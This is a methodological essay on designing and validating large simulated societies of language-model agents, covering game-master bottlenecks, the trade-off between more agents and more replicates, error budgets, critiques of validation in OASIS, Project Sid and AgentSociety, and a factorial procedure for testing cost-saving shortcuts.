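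Concordia, a simulation framework that Vezhnevets and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a fully narrated world. Agents state what they want to do, and a language model determines what happens, like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game. Zhang and colleagues call this a bottleneck in large simulations.

A single game master is slow because one outcome can depend on another. If Klaus and Isabella both want the last table in the café, the game master has to settle one request before it can answer the other. As with agents that act one after another, 30,000 actions would take hours per step, and extra GPUs wouldn't help. The prompts would also grow with the population. If the game master needed 20 tokens about every agent to keep the world consistent, each call would have 600,000 input tokens. A step with one action per agent would then use 18 billion tokens and cost about $1,800 on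 GPT-6 Luna, and doubling the number of agents would quadruple that cost.

A builder can divide the work among several game masters, for instance one per neighbourhood, so that each has a shorter prompt and a shorter queue. But people, money and news move between neighbourhoods, so the game masters need a shared record, and if code keeps that record, code again handles much of the world.

Code can handle only the situations its programmer anticipated. If protesters want to block a road with furniture, a coded city needs a rule for blocked roads, whereas a language model acting as game master can work out the consequences without one. Smallville combined the two approaches, using code for movement and a language model for the state of objects such as the coffee machine. Each of those calls to the model concerned one object, so the model didn't have to track the whole town.

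## Should a fixed budget buy more agents, better agents or more runs?

After deciding how the agents work, a builder can spend the rest of the budget on more agents, a better model or more replicates (repeats of the same simulation with different random seeds). Each multiplies the cost, so in the simplest case 10,000 agents in one run cost as much as 1,000 agents in ten runs.

For most questions, the ten runs are a better use of the budget. Some questions need a very large population, but the experimental results that builders cite in favour of size may only reflect having more text to read or more data to average.

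### More agents and more helpful advice

Yang and colleagues argue that a large population is crucial for simulating group behaviour accurately. To test this in OASIS, they reused the 196 core agents who had discussed whether the writer Halen should attempt a great novel. They ran the discussion for 30 time steps with these agents alone, then with 10,000 ordinary agents added, then with 100,000. They asked the same 196 agents for advice each time, so differences in the answers could not come from asking different agents.

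The answers were much more diverse with 10,196 agents than with 196, judging by a map that places similar texts close together. GPT-4o-mini also rated them more helpful, and the answers improved again with 100,196 agents. Yang and colleagues suggest that the core agents benefited from reading a wider range of responses.

But helpful answers aren't necessarily realistic. The judge's prompt described the answers as coming from two AI assistants and listed nine criteria, including depth of explanation, politeness and references to reliable sources. A real X user's reply of "go for it" would score badly on most of them. The larger population may therefore have improved the agents' advice without making them more realistic substitutes for people.

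The extra agents also wrote posts, which gave the recommendation system more to choose from. Agents that read different things will probably give different advice, even if nobody replies to them. A builder could test this by running the 196 agents without the other 10,000 and giving them a feed of posts copied from the 10,196-agent run. If their advice became just as varied, the 10,000 ordinary agents would have contributed only their posts, which the builder could generate once and reuse in every run.

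The mix of agents changed with population size too. Core agents, whose profiles came from real users, made up all of the smallest population, 2% of the middle one and 0.2% of the largest. Yang and colleagues don't mention repeating any of the three runs. The 196 answers within a run come from agents that took part in the same discussion, so they are not independent evidence about the effect of size.

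### A herd effect that appeared with 10,000 agents

In their other comparison, Yang and colleagues posted false statements on the simulated Reddit, such as "Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta". A third of the posts started with one like, a third with one dislike and a third with neither. GPT-4o then rated each comment from 1 (fully agrees with the false statement) to 10 (completely rejects it).

With 100 agents, the three groups of posts got similar ratings. With 10,000 agents, comments on the posts that started with a dislike rejected the statements significantly more than comments on the other posts did. Yang and colleagues conclude that the herd effect gets stronger as the number of agents increases.

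However, each post got no more comments or readings in the larger population, because the number of posts grew too. The last column below shows comments per post, which is the comments per step multiplied by the 30 steps and divided by the number of posts.

| Agents | False posts | New comments per step | Comments per post over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 219 | 14 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 2,191 | 129 | 1.8 |
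| 10,000 | 21,919 | 1,393 | 1.9 |

In both respects, the run with 10,000 agents was like 100 small runs side by side, so it isn't obvious why its agents would follow the herd more.

A simpler explanation is that the small run had too few comments to detect the effect. With 100 agents, each group of posts received fewer than five comments per step. If ratings typically vary by 3 points from one comment to another, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 3.8 points at each step, compared with 0.4 points with 10,000 agents. A true difference of one point would be clear only in the larger run.

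Yang and colleagues also report a noticeable increase in the ratings, which they interpret as a large group correcting itself. The increase may depend on the group's size, because more precise measurement would not by itself raise an average. Running the 100-agent version 100 times would test this, using roughly as many model calls as the large run and producing as many comments. If the pooled comments showed the same herd effect and the same increase, the large population would only have made the measurements more precise.

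### Ten times the ratings, a third of the noise

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue for simulating more agents, on the grounds that results from a small sample of people fluctuate too much to reproduce. Their platform, *GenSim*, supports up to 100,000 agents.

A small Llama model predicted how users of a film website would rate particular films, on a scale with ten possible marks from 0.5 to 5. The simulations covered 3,200, 32,000, 320,000 and 3.2 million pairs of a user and a film, with ten runs at each size. Each mark's share of all ratings varied between runs, and the sum of the standard deviations for the ten marks fell sharply as the number of pairs grew.

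The same is true of any opinion poll. If a mark makes up 10% of the ratings, its share has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points with 3,200 independent ratings and 0.02 points with 3.2 million. Each tenfold increase in the number of ratings cuts the standard deviation to about a third.

The model predicted every rating separately, so no simulated user influenced another. Ten runs of 3,200 ratings would be as informative as one run of 32,000. The experiment is a good reason to collect enough answers, but it doesn't show that they must come from one large society. For many social questions, an error of half a percentage point is already small enough.

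### One history of 500 agents

*Project Sid* has the opposite problem because it simulated a fairly large society only once. All its results on culture come from that run, which had 500 agents and lasted two and a half hours. Each of the six towns started with 33 agents, and the other 302 lived in the countryside.

The team tracked the spread of ideas by having a language model extract common themes, such as dancing or meditation, from the agents' goals and counting how often each came up. Agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about the environment, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. The team concluded that different societies spread their ideas independently.

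With one run, at least three explanations are possible:

- The randomly generated personalities in Woodhaven happened to include more nature lovers.
- One agent brought up the environment early on and the others copied it, as they might have copied anything else.
- The name suggested the theme. All the agents had the towns' names in their memories, and "Woodhaven" sounds like a place for people who care about trees.

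Repeated runs would distinguish between these explanations. If Woodhaven became the green town in every run, even with new personalities, the name or location would be the likely cause, and swapping two towns' names would show which. If a different town became green each time, the theme would depend on the personalities or on chance. Adding 5,000 agents to the single run would not answer the question, because it would still produce only one history of Woodhaven.

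The measure of religious spread has the same weakness. The 20 priests all started in Meadowbrook and were strongly motivated to convert others to Pastafarianism, which worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The team counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent could therefore be counted as a direct convert for mocking the religion by name, or as an indirect convert for saying it wanted spaghetti for dinner.

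Agents could move up this scale but not down, so the number of converts could not fall. It was still rising after two hours. A few runs without priests would show how many agents are counted as converts because of ordinary talk about food. A few more with priests would show whether steady growth is typical, since in some runs the religion might never leave Meadowbrook.

### When the outcome is a lottery

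The number of agents partly determines how misleading a single run can be. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which randomly paired agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Nearly all populations eventually agreed on one word.

In small populations, an early lucky streak could determine which word won. When agents based on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest of four populations and 72%, 98% and 100% in the larger ones. A researcher who ran the smallest population only once would see the agents agree completely and might take the winning word for their collective preference, even though "White" had a 37% chance of winning.

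The population size at which one word always won ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. A large population can therefore make repeat runs unnecessary, but there is no general rule for how large it has to be, so the builder has to do repeat runs to find out.

*Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes a theoretical model with a similar division between a drift regime, in which chance determines the consensus, and a selection regime, in which interaction amplifies weak biases.

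Flint and colleagues could do 1,000 runs per setting because their agents remembered only their last five encounters, which allows just 1,365 different memories. They built a table of the model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, and during the runs each agent drew its word using those probabilities. In tests, this closely matched direct calls to the model. Once the table exists, extra runs need no more model calls. The method works only if a builder can list every situation an agent might face, which is impossible for a resident of Smallville.

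### Three sources of error

A formula helps with dividing a budget. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the share of people who would pass on a message, and averages the result over R runs with N agents each:

expected squared error = bias² + (run variance + agent variance ÷ N) ÷ R

- **Bias** is the gap between the truth and the average that the simulation would give over endlessly many runs. It comes from things like an agreeable model or an unrealistic feed.
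- **Run variance** measures how much results differ between runs because of events that affect many agents at once, such as an early post that everyone reads. Correlated answers increase it.
- **Agent variance** comes from the separate choices of individual agents.

Suppose that on average 30% of agents pass on the message, so the agent variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose also that results typically differ by 5 percentage points from run to run, a variance of 0.0025, and that the bias is 10 points. The random error in the table is the square root of the formula without its bias term.

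| Agents per run | Runs | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.0 points | 11.2 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.7 points | 10.0 points |

In the single large run, the agents' separate choices contribute almost nothing to the error, so even a million agents would leave a random error of 5.0 points. Ten runs of 1,000 agents cost the same as the single large run and reduce the random error to 1.6 points, but neither option removes the bias.

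Even smaller runs look better still. If B is the total number of agents the builder can pay for over all runs, then R = B ÷ N, and the random part of the squared error becomes:

(run variance × N + agent variance) ÷ B

This is lowest when N is 1, but a society needs more than one agent. The formula treats the bias as fixed, although a population too small for the social process would have a larger bias. A sensible plan is to find the smallest population at which the average outcome stops changing with size, then spend the rest of the budget on replicates. Ten runs at each of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 agents would often be enough to find that size.

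Some processes show their general pattern even in small populations. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how likely an agent is to choose an opinion, given how popular that opinion already is. For three models, the curve had the same general shape with 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents. The pull of the majority was similar or somewhat stronger in larger groups, so a small population might understate it.

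The calculation also assumes that run variance is the same at every size. In Flint and colleagues' game, it fell as the population grew, which makes large runs more attractive. If variance were inversely proportional to the number of agents, the average of ten runs of 1,000 agents would have the same random error as one run of 10,000, but only the ten runs would show how much results vary from run to run.

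A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4 to 9.1 points, assuming results follow a bell curve. With three runs and the same standard deviation, the range is 2.6 to 31 points.

### When a better model is worth the money

A better model can reduce the bias, which more agents and more runs can't do. GPT-6 Sol costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna, so the budget for ten runs of 1,000 agents on Luna would pay for five runs of 100 agents on Sol. If Sol cut the bias from 10 points to 5, the random error would rise from 1.6 to 3.0 points, but the total error would fall from 10.1 to 5.8. Under these assumptions, Sol would give a lower total error than Luna even if it reduced the bias by only half a point.

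The choice reverses if the bias is already small. If Luna's bias were 1 point, its runs would have a total error of 1.9 points, while Sol's would have at least 3.0 even with no bias. Repeating a simulation doesn't reveal its bias, so the builder needs real data for comparison. A more expensive model doesn't always match such data better.

Some biases would probably remain with any model. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the possibility that the farmers and miners in *Project Sid*'s villages come from the model's training text. If so, ten replicates might all produce these roles, even with a better model, so agreement between replicates can't show where the roles came from.

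Bias matters less when a study compares two conditions. If a simulation overstates sharing by 10 points both with and without a warning label, the estimated effect of the label is still correct. Random error then becomes the main problem. Suppose the label reduces sharing by 4 points. With one run of 10,000 agents per condition, the difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is too large to detect the effect. With ten runs of 1,000 agents the margin is 4.6 points, and with 100 runs of 100 it is 1.9.

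Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, provide some evidence that differences between conditions are more stable than the rates measured in each condition. They asked language models whether to give part of their money to a partner. With no information about the partner in the prompt, the share of answers in favour of giving rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name had not changed. A report that the partner had previously kept the money reduced giving throughout. Replicates on a commercial model should therefore alternate between conditions. If all the runs of one condition took place on Monday and all those of the other on Friday, a change in the model could look like an effect of the condition.

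### When only a large population will do

If one person in 10,000 would start a protest, a population of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing such a person. Ten runs of 1,000 agents contain, on average, as many potential organisers as one run of 10,000, so repeated small runs are enough to study what one organiser does alone. But if a protest needs ten organisers to find each other, it will practically never start among 1,000 agents, however often the builder repeats the run. A population of 100,000 would contain about ten. The builder could instead place ten organisers in a population of 1,000, but they would make up 1% of it and find each other far too easily.

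Adding agents doesn't help researchers observe rare events that happen to a whole society. If a fishery collapses once in thousands of rounds, observing a collapse takes more rounds or more runs.

**Large networks.** A population of 1,000 can't contain an account with 20,000 followers, and it also cuts cascades short. In the earlier example with an activation rate of 0.1, each post appeared in 200 feeds and led to 6.5 reposts. The original and its reposts would appear in 1,500 feeds in total, so a society of 1,000 would start running out of new readers after one round of reposts. Reposts of those reposts would appear in another 8,450 feeds, and the next round in about 55,000. A study of how a message travels through several communities needs enough agents for those later rounds.

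The number of agents matters much less if they deal only with a fixed set of neighbours. In one of Wu and Xiao's rule-based simulations, where players on a ring copied their most successful neighbour, the share of cooperators stayed the same from 10 players to 100,000.

Some social processes work only below or above a certain number of agents. Wu and Xiao found that cooperation among randomly paired, rule-based players who remember each other collapsed when the population reached somewhere between 20 and 40, because the same two players no longer met often enough.

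Gossip also stops working when the population grows too large. When the victim of a selfish partner told four random agents, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3% as the population grew from 10 to 1,000. A public record of the same reports kept that share at about 93%. The population at which gossip stopped working was proportional to the number of agents who heard each report times how long they remembered it, so gossip could work in a society twice as large if each victim told twice as many agents.

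In a version with language-model agents, a group of 8 punished selfish behaviour ten times, while a group of 64 never did so in 945 opportunities. A researcher who tested only the small group would be wrong about the large one, so a study of a size threshold needs populations on both sides of it. These populations may be quite small, since 64 agents were enough to reveal the difference here.

Wu and Xiao also propose a way to estimate such limits before paying for a large run:

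effect of a piece of information = how often it reaches a decision × how much it changes that decision

The builder can often work out the first number from the program's code, and gets the second by testing single decisions. If information can reach agents in several ways, the builder adds up the effects, provided they don't influence each other. In a test on another team's published model, the predicted threshold was too low by a factor of 2 to 2.5. That is accurate enough to choose which population sizes to try, but not to replace the runs.

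The wording of a prompt can determine whether population size affects a model's responses. When Wu and Xiao told models how many participants had reported a partner, they detected no difference in responses between stated populations of 40, 200 and 1,000. When they added the percentage, the responses of the two models they tested this way also depended on population size.

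## How can a finding be separated from the shortcuts that produced it?

Builders usually defend a simulation by comparing its results with real events. This comparison tests the language model, the agents' profiles, the simulated world and every shortcut at once. If the results don't match, it doesn't show which of these caused the error, and even a good match can come from two errors that cancel out. To find out what a shortcut does, a builder also has to compare the simulation with a version that doesn't use it.

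### OASIS and 198 real cascades

Yang and colleagues took their 198 cascades from two public collections of tweets for research on rumours. They simulated up to 150 minutes of each and tracked how many users shared the post (scale), the length of the longest chain of reposts (depth), and the largest number of users at any one level of the chain (breadth). For each measure they calculated:

error = √(average squared gap between the simulated and real curves) ÷ real value at the end

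The average error was about 30%. Scale and breadth were not consistently too high or too low, but the simulated chains were too short.

An error of 30% is hard to judge without a baseline. Suppose a real cascade grows quickly and then levels off, reaching half its eventual size after 25 minutes. A straight line from zero to the correct size at 150 minutes would also have an error of about 30%. The line has an advantage because it is drawn using the final size, but OASIS has a similar one because its agents represent users who took part in the real cascade. The simulated post can't reach thousands of people who ignored the real one, so a shortcut that made agents too likely to repost would add only a limited amount of error.

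The comparison can detect large faults. For example, the error rose when Yang and colleagues activated every agent at every step, and again when they removed the feed. The comparison is less useful for small faults or pairs of faults that offset each other, such as an overactive model and an activation rate that is too low.

The missing depth might itself come from a shortcut. Yang and colleagues blame the simple feed and thin profiles, but activation sampling can also shorten chains, because each further repost has to wait for another agent to wake. If each link depends on one particular agent with a 0.1 chance of waking per step, a link takes ten steps on average, so a 50-step run has time for about five. Measuring depth at several activation rates would show whether this matters.

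The match also says little about the million-agent run, which had mostly generated profiles and activation rates that the researchers set by hand.

### AgentSociety's five experiments

Piao and colleagues say in the journal version of their paper, published online in July 2026, that AgentSociety's results align with those of real-world experiments. The April 2026 version describes five experiments.

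| Experiment | Main result | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control debate | 52% of agents became more polarised when they heard only their own side, against 39% in open discussion | The general idea of echo chambers |
| Inflammatory messages | They spread further than neutral ones, and suspending accounts worked better than cutting links | Earlier research on how such messages spread |
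| Basic income of $1,000 a month | Consumption rose and depression scores fell | The direction of results from a trial in Texas |
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | The share of residents travelling fell from 70–90% to about 30%, then recovered | Real daily trips over nine days |
| Low-carbon travel campaigns | All six campaigns reduced emissions | Earlier research on personal norms |

Only the hurricane experiment, with 1,000 agents in Columbia, South Carolina, uses a real series of measurements. It could reveal a shortcut that made agents react a day late or not at all. But Piao and colleagues normalised both the simulated and real curves, so a shortcut that halved everyone's trips throughout would not show. The agents also received weather updates, so they had little need of a realistic society around them to decide to stay at home. The simulated response differed slightly from the real one in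 size and speed at the peak. A shortcut could have caused this, but there was no run without shortcuts to compare it with.

The basic income comparison is weaker because it covers only the direction of two changes. If each direction were a coin toss, one simulation in four would get both right. The comparison also would not detect a shortcut that doubled the effect of the payments.

The remaining three experiments could reveal a faulty shortcut only if it reversed a familiar pattern. In the gun control debate, for example, 89% of agents became more moderate when they heard only opposing arguments. This may reflect how people behave, or it may result from language models' tendency to produce agreement. A comparison with human participants could help distinguish the two.

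When Piao and colleagues report the number of agents in these experiments, it is 200, "hundreds" or 1,000. The experiments therefore don't test whether the results hold with 10,000 agents, which the system can run.

### The case against current validation

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on simulated societies of language-model agents in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). In 22, the only main form of validation was subjective, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable or noting a resemblance to a known social pattern. They report that no paper did the sensitivity analysis it needed and that most relied on a single run. The review later appeared in a journal as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025).

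One standard for judging a simulation is operational validity, which means that its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose across the situations it is meant to cover. Many simulations of social media fail this test even when they use real data. Their builders check whether the agents' posts resemble real posts in style, but the purpose is to study an algorithm or a platform rule. For that purpose, the timing of users' reactions to one another and the way the platform responds matter more than style.

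Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that the order in which agents act, the rules of interaction and the information agents start with can determine the outcome, although researchers often treat these as implementation details. A simulation can therefore produce convincing conversations and still wrongly predict the effects of a different policy. They also warn that researchers who present a few striking runs can easily overlook how much the results vary.

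One proposed remedy is to write the simulation down as a Markov game, a mathematical description of how a system moves from one state to the next as several agents act. The description has to specify who acts at each step, which activation sampling changes, and what each agent can see, which a shorter feed changes. These shortcuts would then be part of the model, and readers could question them like any other assumption.

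Li and Tao argue this case without running experiments. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition, and changed only the layout of the instruction that the agent is strategic and wants to maximise its payoff. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the instruction was a bulleted list than when it was plain prose. The largest gap in cooperation rates between layouts was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

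A builder might easily make such a change to save tokens, and anyone who tested it only on DeepSeek would conclude that it was harmless. Other changes had little effect. In the same game, presenting the history of play differently mostly moved cooperation by less than 10 points. The evidence on timing is mixed too, since Imel and Qi found no clear sign that the order of updates changed their main result. The critics are right that such details can dominate a result, but a builder has to measure which ones do for a given model and claim.

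### What builders can say in reply

The builders' best reply is that a model needs to be accurate only for its purpose, which is also what operational validity requires. A city that wants to know roughly when travel recovers after a storm doesn't need agents that hold lifelike conversations. Yang and colleagues also did more validation than most, comparing their cascades with real data and testing individual components.

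Another fair objection is that a sensitivity analysis can require too many runs. Larooij and Törnberg themselves note that the number grows exponentially with the number of settings. Ten settings with two values each give 1,024 combinations to test.

Ye and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the claim. If a simulation only generates ideas for further research, it is enough to show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs tests of the design choices that could produce the same pattern, and policy advice needs the most testing. This seems a reasonable compromise. Under it, the builders' reply is strongest for exploratory work, but doesn't justify a claim about misinformation based on a single run with a million agents.

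The review's finding about sensitivity analysis is also somewhat dated, because its search ended in March 2025, before Guan and colleagues' substitution test and Imel and Qi's comparison of schedules appeared.

### People or deployed AI agents?

Before testing a shortcut, a builder has to decide what the simulation should match. If the target is human groups, the builder has to measure how far the simplified version differs from the full version and how far the full version differs from people. The simplified version can be more accurate than the full one, as OASIS was with activation sampling. The activation rate should therefore be set using data on people, and the final comparison should use separate data.

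A simulation of deployed AI agents should match the system that the company actually runs, including its model, prompts, memory, temperature and timing. If those agents all check for messages every three minutes, the simulation should wake all of them that often, and activation sampling introduces an error. If the company reuses stored answers to save money, the simulation should too. The simulation's accuracy can be checked against logs from the real agents, but not against data on human behaviour.

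The herd behaviour in OASIS may accurately describe AI agents that run on a similar model with similar instructions, even though it is wrong for people. Agents and people differed most clearly on comments that started with a dislike. People tended to push the score back up, while the agents disliked the comment further or gave it fewer likes.

### A procedure for testing shortcuts

1. **State the claim and the tolerance.** Choose the collective outcome and decide how large a change would alter the conclusion, before seeing any results.
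2. **Run the full version** at a size where it is affordable, with replicates. Each agent makes its own decision at every step at which the real person or AI agent would, using the best model and the longest memory under consideration.
3. **Switch on one shortcut at a time**, using the same profiles, network and random seeds in both versions.
4. **Test combinations**, because one shortcut can remove whatever was compensating for another.
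5. **Compare distributions and timing as well as averages.** Two versions can have the same average catch in a fishery but very different chances of collapse. The date of a peak and the differences between agents can also change while the average stays the same.
6. **Tighten each shortcut until the result stops moving.** For example, double the activation rate, the number of groups that share answers or the length of memory, and repeat.
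7. **Repeat the comparison at larger sizes**, up to the largest at which the full version is affordable.

The tolerance matters because a test with few runs will often find no significant difference even when a shortcut has an effect. Suppose the conclusion would change if a collapse came five rounds earlier or later. If the estimated effect of a shortcut is one round with a margin of error of 2.5, the shortcut passes, because the whole range (−1.5 to 3.5) is within the tolerance. If the margin is seven rounds, the range extends beyond the tolerance and the result is inconclusive.

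In Ye and colleagues' simulation of a debate about AI regulation, changing the activation rate had no significant effect on echo chambers. In their other paper, where each pair of runs shared a random seed, the activation rate had a significant effect with all four models. Sharing seeds removes some of the chance variation between runs, which may explain the difference, but the tests may also have differed in other ways.

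Tightening a shortcut works only when the shortcut has a natural full setting. In the same debate, raising the number of recommended posts from 5 to 10 increased the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 54.2% to 56.8%. If the feed is short only to save tokens, the builder should try 20 posts and then 40. If its length represents how much people read, the number should come from data on people, and the difference between the two settings shows how the result depends on reading habits.

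Ye and colleagues build this distinction into an "audit card" that gives each claim one of four verdicts. A result that changes with a real feature of society is "scope-limited". For instance, agents in their debate interacted mostly with their own side only when the starting network already had enough links within each side. A result that changes with an arbitrary technical choice is "implementation-sensitive". The other two verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive".

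### A worked design with four shortcuts

Suppose 1,000 agents share a fishery for 50 rounds, and the outcome is the round in which the stock collapses. The agents form 100 groups of ten with the same listed characteristics. In the full version, each agent makes its own call to GPT-6 Sol every round, and the prompt includes the total catch in each of the last ten rounds. The builder wants to test four shortcuts:

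- **Activation:** ten random groups decide in each round, and the other agents repeat their last decision.
- **Cheaper model:** GPT-6 Luna replaces Sol.
- **Shared answers:** all ten members of a group copy one answer.
- **Short memory:** the prompt includes only the last round's catch.

Four shortcuts, each on or off, give 16 combinations, and ten replicates of each make 160 runs. At AgentSociety's prompt length and without reasoning tokens, the runs would cost about $1,700. Nearly 80% of that pays for the 20 runs in which every agent calls Sol in every round.

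Testing combinations matters because shortcuts that are harmless alone can distort the results when used together. The table shows invented results for two of the four shortcuts, giving the average round in which collapse occurred.

| | All agents decide | 10% decide |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 40 | 38 |
| Shared answers | 37 | 20 |

A run with both activation sampling and shared answers collapses in round 20. Separate tests would suggest round 35, because activation sampling alone brings the collapse forward by two rounds and shared answers alone by three. Shared answers make the catch swing more from round to round. Agents can cut back after a bad round when they all decide every time, but activation sampling makes 90% of them repeat their last decision instead.

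Running all 16 combinations also gives more precise estimates, because every run helps measure every shortcut. To find the average effect of short memory, the builder compares the 80 runs with it to the 80 without it. If the round in which collapse occurs has a standard deviation of eight rounds, the margin of error is about 2.5 rounds. Comparing only ten runs of the full version with ten that have short memory gives a margin of seven rounds.

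A half-fraction design uses eight of the 16 combinations, takes 80 runs and costs about $840. One good choice is every combination with an even number of shortcuts switched on, which gives none, each of the six pairs, and all four. The margin for each shortcut's average effect rises to 3.5 rounds.

The saving has a price, because some effects can no longer be told apart. In these eight combinations, whenever activation and shared answers are both on or both off, so are the cheaper model and short memory. If runs collapse early, the builder can't tell whether the first pair or the second is responsible. The same problem affects the other pairs:

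| Extra effect of combining | Looks the same as the extra effect of combining |
|---|---|
| Activation and shared answers | Cheaper model and short memory |
| Activation and cheaper model | Shared answers and short memory |
| Activation and short memory | Cheaper model and shared answers |

The estimated effect of each shortcut also includes any extra effect that appears only when the other three are combined. These three-way effects may be large in a simulated society with a tipping point, although builders often assume they are small.

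Adding the four combinations with a single shortcut would separate the pairs if three-way effects are negligible. But this would raise the cost to almost $1,660, because one of those combinations again needs full calls to Sol. The last four combinations would add only about $13, so it would make sense to run all 16. The half design is most useful as a first screen, or when there are many more shortcuts to test.

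Ten replicates are enough to find large changes in the average, but not to rule out rare disasters. If a fishery survives all ten runs, the true chance of collapse could still be as high as 26%. Versions that combine several shortcuts need so little computing that a builder can run them hundreds of times, but a claim about rare collapses also needs many runs of the full version for comparison.

### Why a pass at 1,000 agents may fail at a million

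Some shortcuts distort results more as the population grows, even if their settings stay the same. Suppose the fishery keeps its 100 groups, and all agents in a group share one copied answer. With 1,000 agents, the standard deviation between rounds in the share that overharvests is about three times what it would be if every agent decided independently. With a million agents it is 100 times as large, because there are still only 100 independent decisions.

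A fixed-length feed has a similar problem. If 1,000 agents write 20 posts in a step and each agent reads ten, each sees half the posts. At the same rate, a million agents would write 20,000 posts, and each would see one in 2,000. The recommendation system therefore has far more influence over what agents read in the large run than in the small test.

Delays can also accumulate along a chain of reposts. If activation sampling adds two steps to each link, news arrives four steps late after two links and 12 steps late after six. A small population may have no chains that long, and it may also lack the rare agents whose behaviour a cheaper model gets wrong.

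The builder should check how the gap between the full simulation and the version with the shortcut changes as the number of agents grows. If the gap stays at one percentage point with 300, 1,000 and 3,000 agents, there is some reason to trust the shortcut in a somewhat larger run. If it grows from one point to two and then four, the shortcut has failed even if four points is within the tolerance, because the gap is likely to be larger at the size the builder intends to run.

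When a simulation is too large to run in full, the builder can still compare two versions that use the shortcut, for instance one with 100 groups of agents sharing answers and one with 200. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a full run, since both may have the same fault. A claim about a million agents then rests partly on extrapolation from smaller full runs.

### What a paper should report

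A paper on a large simulated society should give readers enough information to judge whether a shortcut could have produced the finding:

- The claim, the tolerance set in advance, and whether the claim concerns people or deployed AI agents.
- Every shortcut and its setting, including who acts at each step, in what order, what they see and what they remember.
- The exact model versions, dates of the runs, temperature and full prompts, including the layout of the profiles.
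- The number of agents, time steps, model calls and activations per agent, with core and ordinary agents listed separately.
- The share of failed calls at each time step, and what an agent does when its call fails.
- The number of replicates and the results of all of them, with distributions and timing as well as averages.
- The largest size at which the full version ran, and the difference each shortcut made there, with its margin of error.
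- The combinations of shortcuts tested, and any effects that the design could not separate.
- How the difference between the full and cheap versions changed with the number of agents.
- Any comparison with real data, including a simple baseline and whether the same data helped to set up the simulation.
- The choices that changed the result, and those that nobody tested.
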